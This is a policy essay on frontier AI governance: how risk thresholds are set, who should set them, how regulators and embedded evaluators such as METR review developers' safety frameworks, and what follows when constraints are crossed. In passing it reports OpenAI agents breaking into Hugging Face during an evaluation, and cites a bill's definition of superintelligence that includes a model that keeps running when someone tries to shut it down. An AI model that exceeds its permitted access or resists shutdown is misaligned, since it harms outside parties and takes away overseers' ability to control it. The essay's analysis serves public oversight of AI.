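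Experts can be badly wrong even about an experiment with a clear outcome. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Their forecast for the AI group erred on the side of caution, but it was about five times too high, an error of 0.7 powers of ten. A forecast of a catastrophe would probably be less accurate, and nobody could check it within eight weeks.

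The evidence differs a lot between risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to derive common thresholds for misuse from expected harm, using models that link benchmark scores to damage, but found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biology. A regulator might therefore set a numerical threshold for some cyber risks years before it could set one for biological weapons.

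### When a number misleads, and when its absence does

A number is most likely to mislead when it looks more precise than the evidence behind it. If METR had published only its 11.3-hour estimate for Sol, readers would not have known that a different scoring rule gave more than 270 hours. Touzet and colleagues support putting figures on AI risk but warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially when they seem exact. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a range and showing how the result changes with the main assumptions.

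Probabilistic thresholds can also conceal the value judgements behind them, as participants in the Paris talks warned in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. The highest limit is 100,000 times the lowest, a gap far larger than the estimation error in the worked example, and better measurement would not settle which limit is right for AI.

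Leaving out the number can mislead just as much. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five developers' frameworks and found that none included a process for estimating the probability of its risks. They argue that leaving a risk out of such a framework implies that it is small enough to ignore. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk is not necessarily low, and that a developer should publish even a guess so that others can criticise it.

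Collman and colleagues publish through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest risk estimates to count against the developers. But their argument for publishing estimates doesn't depend on that belief. A developer that thinks the risk is tiny should be equally willing to show how it reached its estimate.

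A poor risk estimate is unsafe as the only test for releasing a model, because a developer could adjust the estimate's assumptions until the model passed. It can still help in deciding which dangers to study first, or in showing that a developer doesn't know enough. If a developer can only say that its risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year, it can't show that it meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The public would learn this from the range, but not from a framework that called the same risk "acceptable".

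## Who should set each threshold for AI?

Better measurement would show a developer how large a risk is, but not how much of it other people should have to accept. A public authority has a stronger claim than the developer to set that limit. Developers know far more about their own models, so they are better placed to work out which capabilities would take a model past the limit.

### The argument from legitimacy

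Most people who could die in an AI catastrophe have no say in any developer's safety framework. They didn't choose the company's directors, and refusing to use its model wouldn't protect them from someone who uses it to attack a hospital or release a virus. HSE bases legal limits on each person's right to protection. A company can't fairly decide how far that right extends when it receives much of the benefit of deploying the model. Koessler and colleagues also cite legitimacy as a reason for governments to set risk thresholds.

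British MPs reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) wrote that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of ten gaps it listed in Britain's AI safety framework was the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

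Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the hearings showed that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. One company could therefore release a model that another would consider unsafe, without either breaking its promise.

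The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits. It also wants the public to know who sets the limits, what evidence they are based on, and how to challenge them. The government does not have to follow a select committee's recommendations.

Some AI executives have themselves described very large risks. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is about 1% a year, nearly 100 times HSE's upper boundary for risks imposed on the public. The comparison is loose because Amodei was talking about AI as a whole, and a very bad future might not kill everyone. None of the main AI laws specifies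 whether a risk of that size is tolerable.

A threshold set by a government can still be illegitimate. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to impose mandatory licences. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

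*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to secret criteria. It points out that American officials have long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. AI rules could do the same. A secret limit also makes an internal constraint much less useful, because a developer can't keep a margin below a figure it doesn't know.

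### The argument from external costs

Abrahamsen and Aven made an economic case in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry* (2012). An accident usually harms people outside the company that caused it. Because the company doesn't bear all of that harm, it tends to accept more risk than society would want.

An illustrative example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by 1 in 1,000. Its expected benefit to society is:

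$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million.

The safeguard is worth twice what it costs. But if the firm has only $1 billion to lose, its own expected benefit is:

$1 billion × 1/1,000 = $1 million.

The firm therefore declines the safeguard. It could agree with the regulator about every probability and still make this choice.

The firm would also choose a looser risk threshold. Suppose the chance of the harm starts at 5 in 1,000, and each of four safeguards would cut it by 1 in 1,000, a benefit worth $10 million to society. The safeguards cost $500,000, $2 million, $5 million and $20 million. The firm buys only the cheapest and accepts a risk of 4 in 1,000. Society would want the first three, which bring the risk down to 2 in 1,000. Under an ALARP duty with k set at 3, the firm would have to buy the $20 million safeguard too, because it costs less than three times its benefit.

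Making developers pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap. In the example, a firm that stood to lose more than $5 billion would buy the $5 million safeguard without a regulator telling it to. Large developers may have that much to lose, and their staff and reputations would suffer too. But a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers have, so liability works worst for the largest catastrophes.

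A company also doesn't capture all the benefits of its product. The British committee calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and much of that gain would go to people other than developers. A firm counting only its own profits might therefore be too cautious, for example if it adopted a safeguard that delayed a useful medical model by a year. So even though a company doesn't bear all the harm its product causes, its internal constraints aren't necessarily all too loose. Its constraints on catastrophic risks probably are, because the harm it doesn't count could be enormous and most safeguards only delay the benefits. A public authority can at least count the harms and benefits to people outside the company.

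### The case for leaving it to developers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, argues that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but could expose society to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. In return, they must disclose evidence that the state can check and use to write better rules later.

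Legislators can easily draw a technical threshold in the wrong place. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face when the two introduced the bill. The ban's reach would depend heavily on how strong each ability has to be and how many a model must have.

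Knowing how a model works doesn't give a developer special insight into how many deaths are tolerable. Governments can also acquire technical knowledge, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, although the institute depends on developers' cooperation and on attracting staff. There are few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

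#### Limits that go out of date

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This keeps the decision with elected representatives but slows it down. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that in October 2026, senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

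A limit on harm is likely to stay appropriate for longer than a limit on computation. An accident that kills 1,000 people will be just as bad in ten years, whereas training with 10^26 operations will probably produce a much more capable model by then. Legislators could therefore set the tolerable level of harm in law and let a regulator update the technical measures.

#### Weak rules that last

Early laws may copy what the industry already does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares American state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Once a weak threshold is law, developers can present compliance with it as proof that they are safe enough.

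In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed starting with rough commitments and improving them. A developer would promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gained a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. Companies could begin before the science was settled, and regulators could later build on what worked. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

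The approach has produced most of the existing thresholds, and waiting for perfect ones would have been a mistake. Its weakness is that a developer can loosen its commitments as well as tighten them. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause. A public ceiling can also be provisional, but the law could let a regulator tighten it quickly and require published evidence before loosening it, much as aviation authorities require evidence before they let an airline relax its fatigue limits.

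#### Capture

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates, a problem known as capture. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a Center for Democracy & Technology paper that warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from newcomers. OpenAI supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, and large developers can generally afford compliance costs that would deter small ones.

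People disagree about when cooperation between government and companies gives the companies too much influence over their regulators. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* praises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, for usually developing its guidance with the private sector and updating it often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, a government AI centre, would develop the missing measurements with the firms it would measure.

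A regulator captured by industry might set a ceiling no stricter than the developers would have chosen. That could be worse than no ceiling if it displaced stricter rules. The Institute for Security and Technology fears that Congress could override state AI laws before the federal system works, leaving neither in force. The risk of capture is therefore a weak reason to let companies set the ceiling themselves, though it is a good reason to publish the evidence behind the ceiling and let outsiders challenge it.

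### What experts said in 2024

In a survey, Schuett and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were researchers outside it. The 166 who took part rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 of them rated those on who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
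|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |

Giving companies sole control over thresholds was the least popular of the survey's 98 statements, and giving them sole control temporarily was the second least popular. Participants generally wanted several groups to set thresholds together. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

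The results don't settle who should have the final say. A participant who rejected "governments alone" might still want a government to decide after consulting companies and the public. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questionnaire may have implied it. The participants were not a random sample of experts, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain. They answered in September and October 2024, before any of the three American state laws existed and well before the security incidents of 2026.

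### Dividing the work

A government could set the tolerable harm and leave developers to derive their capability thresholds from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model may not raise the annual chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage by more than 1 in 1,000. A developer estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack. It also estimates how much a model would help each group, depending on the model's score on a set of hacking tasks:

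| Score on hacking tasks | Added chance of success for each group | Added risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 5,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 500 |

The developer would set its threshold somewhere between 40% and 60%, and require stronger safeguards for any model that scored higher. Ministers could choose the 1 in 1,000 limit without understanding the hacking tasks. Outside experts could dispute the number of groups or their chances of success without reopening the question of how much damage is tolerable. The estimates would still be very uncertain, so the developer would also need a safety margin.

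Companies may resist this arrangement. Schuett and colleagues asked participants whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds. Private-sector participants were almost neutral on average (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). Only about a fifth of participants were from the private sector, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act would set part of a national risk threshold. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures as New York's RAISE Act. This would give developers a common measure of severity but, as in New York, no figure for likelihood. Congress could complete the threshold by adding the highest annual probability of catastrophe it would accept.

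#### A common hazard scale

A government could also define the levels of danger itself. An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies write a scale of AI hazards within six months. Each level would have required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents before publication.

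The proposal borrows from the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels define four sets of precautions, and work with the Ebola virus requires the strictest. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels follow a similar principle, but Anthropic chose them and can change them. With a public scale, "level 3" would mean the same thing at every company, and a developer could add stricter constraints but could not lower the level.

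A hazard scale is practical because nobody needs to calculate the annual probability of a catastrophe. The agencies would still implicitly decide how much risk was acceptable when they chose the safeguards for each level. If they didn't explain that decision, the public would find it as hard to challenge as a company's.

Six months is also very little time. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts haven't agreed on how to evaluate loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even models' abilities in hacking and weapons development. The agencies might manage a first version for hacking, where testers can at least count successful attacks. For loss of control, they would probably have to publish something rough and revise it, as Karnofsky proposed that companies do.

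Senator Maria Cantwell backed a related plan in October 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST would develop risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release. The Cato Institute likes the plan's reliance on NIST because the agency's guidance is normally voluntary. Voluntary guidance can help developers choose their own constraints, but they are free to ignore it, so Congress would have to make the standards binding for them to serve as a legal limit on risk. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also calls for legislation that sorts AI systems by risk and imposes heavier duties on the more dangerous ones.

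The two approaches can work together. A legislature would state how much harm it would tolerate, an agency would translate that into hazard levels, and each developer would set stricter thresholds suited to its own models. Radiation law has a similar structure.

### Which country's ceiling applies?

Someone in one country can use a model trained in California to attack a hospital in another. The United States can stop the developer from training the model, and the attacker's country may be able to block its sale. The hospital's country may be unable to do either.

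The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged this problem for Britain. Companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Chinese developers increasingly release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A British ceiling could restrict companies that offer such a model in Britain, but Britain couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

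Large markets have more influence over risk thresholds. Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations* cites witnesses from Research Ireland, a state funding agency, who expected companies to follow EU standards instead of maintaining separate products for each jurisdiction. If they are right, the strictest large market could set the limit on risk for everyone.

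However, a company can also withhold a model from a country with strict limits. This protects people there well against local harms, such as those from an unfair hiring tool, but much less against a pandemic or a computer worm, which could start wherever the model is still available and then spread. For those harms, a country's ceiling on risk protects its people only if the developer follows it everywhere.

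Australia plans to apply its rules to frontier companies that operate there, wherever they train their models. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee suggested letting companies that train overseas meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Several countries could then use the results of one evaluation even if they accepted different levels of risk, although a developer selling the same model in all of them would have to meet the strictest limit.

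The same question arises within the United States, between Congress and the states. In November 2026, Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress would then set the minimum level of protection, and California could still demand more. A federal law that overrode every state rule would instead make Congress's choice final, even if it was lax.

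An international ceiling would deal with the problem most directly, but governments are still some way from agreeing on one. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four proposed safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. None of these is a limit on risk, though the AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards for discussion. Governments could eventually write an internationally recommended limit into national law, as they do for radiation doses.

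Until then, the countries where developers are based have the most practical power over frontier models. In the United States, the president has so far encouraged companies to police themselves.

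## Should a regulator review the internal constraint?

A regulator should check whether developers' own thresholds for catastrophic risk are strict enough, as well as whether developers keep to them. If it checks only compliance, a developer can pass by choosing an easy threshold. It is less clear that a regulator should approve every model before release, because that requires more expertise and a clearer standard of acceptable risk.

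### Five degrees of review

| Degree of review | What the reviewer needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer's public documents | Vague or obviously loose thresholds | Whatever the developer leaves out |
| Confidential filing | Unredacted documents and staff to read them | Problems hidden by public redactions | Whatever the developer doesn't file |
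| Audit of compliance | Test records, internal documents and interviews with staff | Broken promises and skipped tests | A threshold that is too loose |
| Judgement of adequacy | A standard of acceptable risk, and the skill to challenge the developer's estimates | A loose threshold, even if the developer keeps to it | Dangers that nobody has foreseen, and later breaches |
| Approval before deployment | All of the above before release, and the power to refuse | An unsafe model before the public can use it | Harm during training or internal use, if approval covers only release |

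Publication costs the state very little and lets researchers, journalists and rivals criticise a threshold, but the developer writes the documents. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game.

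A developer has less reason to leave things out of a confidential filing, because the regulator can read trade secrets without passing them to competitors. But the developer may still disclose too little. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the June breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the EU's reporting duty covers may be part of the reason.

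An auditor needs access to a company's internal information. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. With this kind of access, an auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test or overstated its safeguards.

Approval before deployment is the only one of the five certain to come before the public can use a model, but it can still come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a rule covering only public release would not have stopped them.

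### Keeping a rule that is too loose

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to add strong safeguards once its model can solve 90% of a set of hacking tasks. Its newest model solves 70%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. An auditor checks the records, confirms the score and finds that the developer followed its framework. But outside experts have good evidence that a model solving 50% of the tasks could help a criminal gang shut down a hospital. The developer still passes the audit, because the audit didn't cover whether 90% was the right threshold.

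A compliance audit can favour the less careful company. Suppose a rival sets its threshold at 50% and its model scores 52%. It adds the strong safeguards but forgets to test one, so it fails its audit, although its model is probably much safer than the first company's. If investors and customers look only at the result, both companies learn to promise less. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could have this effect because they mostly test compliance.

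An auditor also needs a rule precise enough to check the company's conduct against. If the rule in a framework is only that the company "may consider" delaying a release, an auditor could not find a breach in any record. According to *Trust but Verify*, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

A reviewer needs a standard to judge whether a threshold is strict enough. If the law caps the risk, the reviewer can check whether a threshold of 90% keeps the risk below the cap. Without a legal cap, the reviewer has to decide for itself how much risk is tolerable or compare developers with each other, and that comparison doesn't help if all their thresholds are too loose.

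### When reviewing a firm's own rules works

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, scholars of regulation, explained when governments should rely on firms' own plans in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can tell firms which equipment to install, set a result they must achieve, or require them to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Prescribing equipment suits an industry whose firms are similar. Setting a result works if the regulator can measure it, as it can with smoke from a chimney. Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring plans, an approach they call *management-based regulation*, when firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure.

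In food safety, for example, a processor works out where contamination could enter, chooses controls such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records for inspectors. A sausage factory and a fish cannery need different controls, and an inspector can't test every product for bacteria.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, since nobody can directly measure a developer's annual risk of catastrophe. Developers may not differ enough to need separate rules, because there are only a few of them and they build broadly similar models. A uniform standard could therefore work for some precautions, such as protecting models from theft, and developers could write the thresholds that depend on their own models and tests.

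Management-based regulation works less well when a firm's interests differ from the public's, because the firm can write a plan that satisfies the regulator and changes little. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version, *enforced self-regulation*, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too lax. The firm's compliance staff do most of the daily inspection and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. Britain's system of accepting offshore safety cases is similar. California enforces AI developers' own rules but does not require a regulator to approve them.

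Ayres and Braithwaite expected firms' own rules to fit their operations better than government rules would, and to change faster. A firm would also find it hard to call its own rule unreasonable. But the regulator has to read every firm's rules, firms may choose wording that makes evasion easy, and compliance staff depend on their employer for their jobs.

A regulator of frontier AI would have little to read, since it might review a dozen frameworks instead of the plans of several thousand factories. Evasive wording is a bigger problem. Phrases such as "as appropriate" are common in the existing frameworks, but a regulator with the power of approval could reject such wording. If the regulator can't tell a strict threshold from a lax one, however, its approval adds nothing, and it would do better to impose a few simple rules that it can check.

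To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator. This would be difficult for AI, because some of the information could help an attacker or a competitor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for more outside review than any American law then in force required. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the framework the company proposed in June, which would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

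Under the framework, at least one qualified outside evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to the company's global revenue. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

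An evaluator could use such a review to say that a threshold was too loose. But the phrase "significant risk" does not specify how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the government could act.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company take in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well its models and training methods are aligned. They would mainly be reviewing compliance. Amodei pointed out that some bank supervisors also work inside the institutions they oversee.

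The same essay suggested checkpoints, which come closer to reviewing whether the constraint is adequate. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, once a model reached a defined level of capability, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) developed these ideas into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), sets them out. Developers would have to assess the risk before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government body or an approved third party would test and audit the models. The authorities could stop a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.

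The authorities could also stop a model that had reached a certain capability without meeting the safety standard for that capability. The standard would be a form of statutory limit if the state wrote it, but if the developer wrote it, the state would be enforcing the developer's own constraint, as California does.

OpenAI made its request on 9 September. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which suggests that a model would have to pass tests before release. Whether the gates would stop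 a release depends on the capability thresholds and on how much authority the independent evaluators have, both of which Congress would still have to decide, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

#### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic went public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. OpenAI was preparing to go public too when it called for regulation.

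NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House accuse the companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. The proposals give this charge only limited support. Anthropic would exempt companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, and OpenAI wants the rules to apply to only a handful of companies and not to restrict open models. The two companies could still gain, because binding rules would stop their largest rivals from saving money on safety, but that would serve the public too.

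The companies' lobbying is a better reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Under that test, a regulator could do little about a threshold that was merely too loose. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation in practice.

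OpenAI also sent mixed signals. In September it endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, and said it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules* that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wanted to override state AI laws. Legislators would learn more from the text of the bills each company supports than from its essays.

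### What embedded evaluators have received so far

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access of any AI company. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

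Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

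Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval, subject to redactions. By mid-October, OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

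Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything that was not already public, not just the narrow categories it described in October.

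METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check whether the conclusions follow from the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could read the same evidence in confidence because it isn't building a competing model. This is one of the better arguments for involving a public authority even where private evaluators already have good access.

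### Reviewers who depend on the company

Private evaluators need the developer's permission to get access, and some are also paid by the developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and company auditors have long had the same problem.

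METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public grants. In August, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. This funding removes the financial conflict of interest, but METR still depends on AI companies for access. Anthropic chose METR and could decline to invite it back.

A regulator could address both problems by charging developers a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and guaranteeing them access by law. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year. The assignment system in Anthropic's June framework would similarly take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

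California has taken a smaller step. Under SB 813, signed in September, the state will write criteria for designating independent evaluators, but the law doesn't itself require developers to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, sets independence standards for AI auditors and creates a public register of them by 2029.

### Scarce expertise and delay

There may not be enough qualified people to review every developer properly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Six researchers with an employee's access also receive the same large volume of documents as an employee, and could spend most of their time keeping up with it.

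Adding reviewers would also create more places where secrets could leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The shortage is a reason for the reviewer to concentrate on the few thresholds that matter most, such as those for biological weapons and for losing control of a model. If the law makes the developer prove that its threshold is strict enough, the reviewer can reject a weak argument without producing a better estimate of its own. It still needs staff skilled enough to recognise a weak argument, and developers can usually pay such people more than a government can.

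The main drawback of requiring a regulator to approve each model is delay. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals fix them before criminals discover them, and each month of review postpones that help. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first suspecting that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. A regulator that had never seen the threshold could hardly have assessed it, the safeguards and the test results in that time.

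A regulator could review the threshold and its safeguards before any model reached it, and would then only have to check the new evidence when a model did. The law could also set a deadline for the regulator's decision, roughly as American merger rules do. Companies planning a large merger notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead if the authorities have not asked for more information or gone to court. A deadline protects developers from a slow regulator, but the regulator must be able to extend it if the evidence is incomplete, or a developer could hold back evidence until the deadline passed.

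### A stamp of approval

If a regulator approves a threshold, people may take the approval as a promise that the model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, make a stronger version of this objection to Amodei's November proposals. They argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that AI companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

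Legislators can at least ensure that a regulator's approval doesn't protect a developer from liability. Amodei argues that a developer should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it complied with every AI regulation. The regulator could also publish the reasons for its decision, including what it could not establish.

None of this answers Westover and Sheffield's main point, that if nobody can judge a model's danger, an approval is little evidence of safety, however carefully the regulator words it. But the developer can't judge the danger either, and without a review it will decide alone, with more to gain from a release. The value of a review depends on what the regulator may do when the evidence is poor. A regulator that can refuse when it is uncertain will delay some models that would have been safe. If it must approve every model it can't prove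 dangerous, the objection is right, and the review could leave the public worse off than having none.

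## What should follow when a developer crosses its own constraint?

A developer that crosses its own constraint should have to report it and correct the problem, and face restrictions if it doesn't. Crossing the constraint alone shouldn't bring the same penalty as breaking a legal limit. Without any consequences, the developer can ignore its constraint, but a heavy penalty gives it a reason to set the constraint so loosely that it will almost never cross it.

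A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold is in breach only if it then uses or releases the model without the safeguards it promised. Crossing a constraint on the safeguards themselves is different, because it means protection is already worse than the developer said it would be.

### The price of a strict promise

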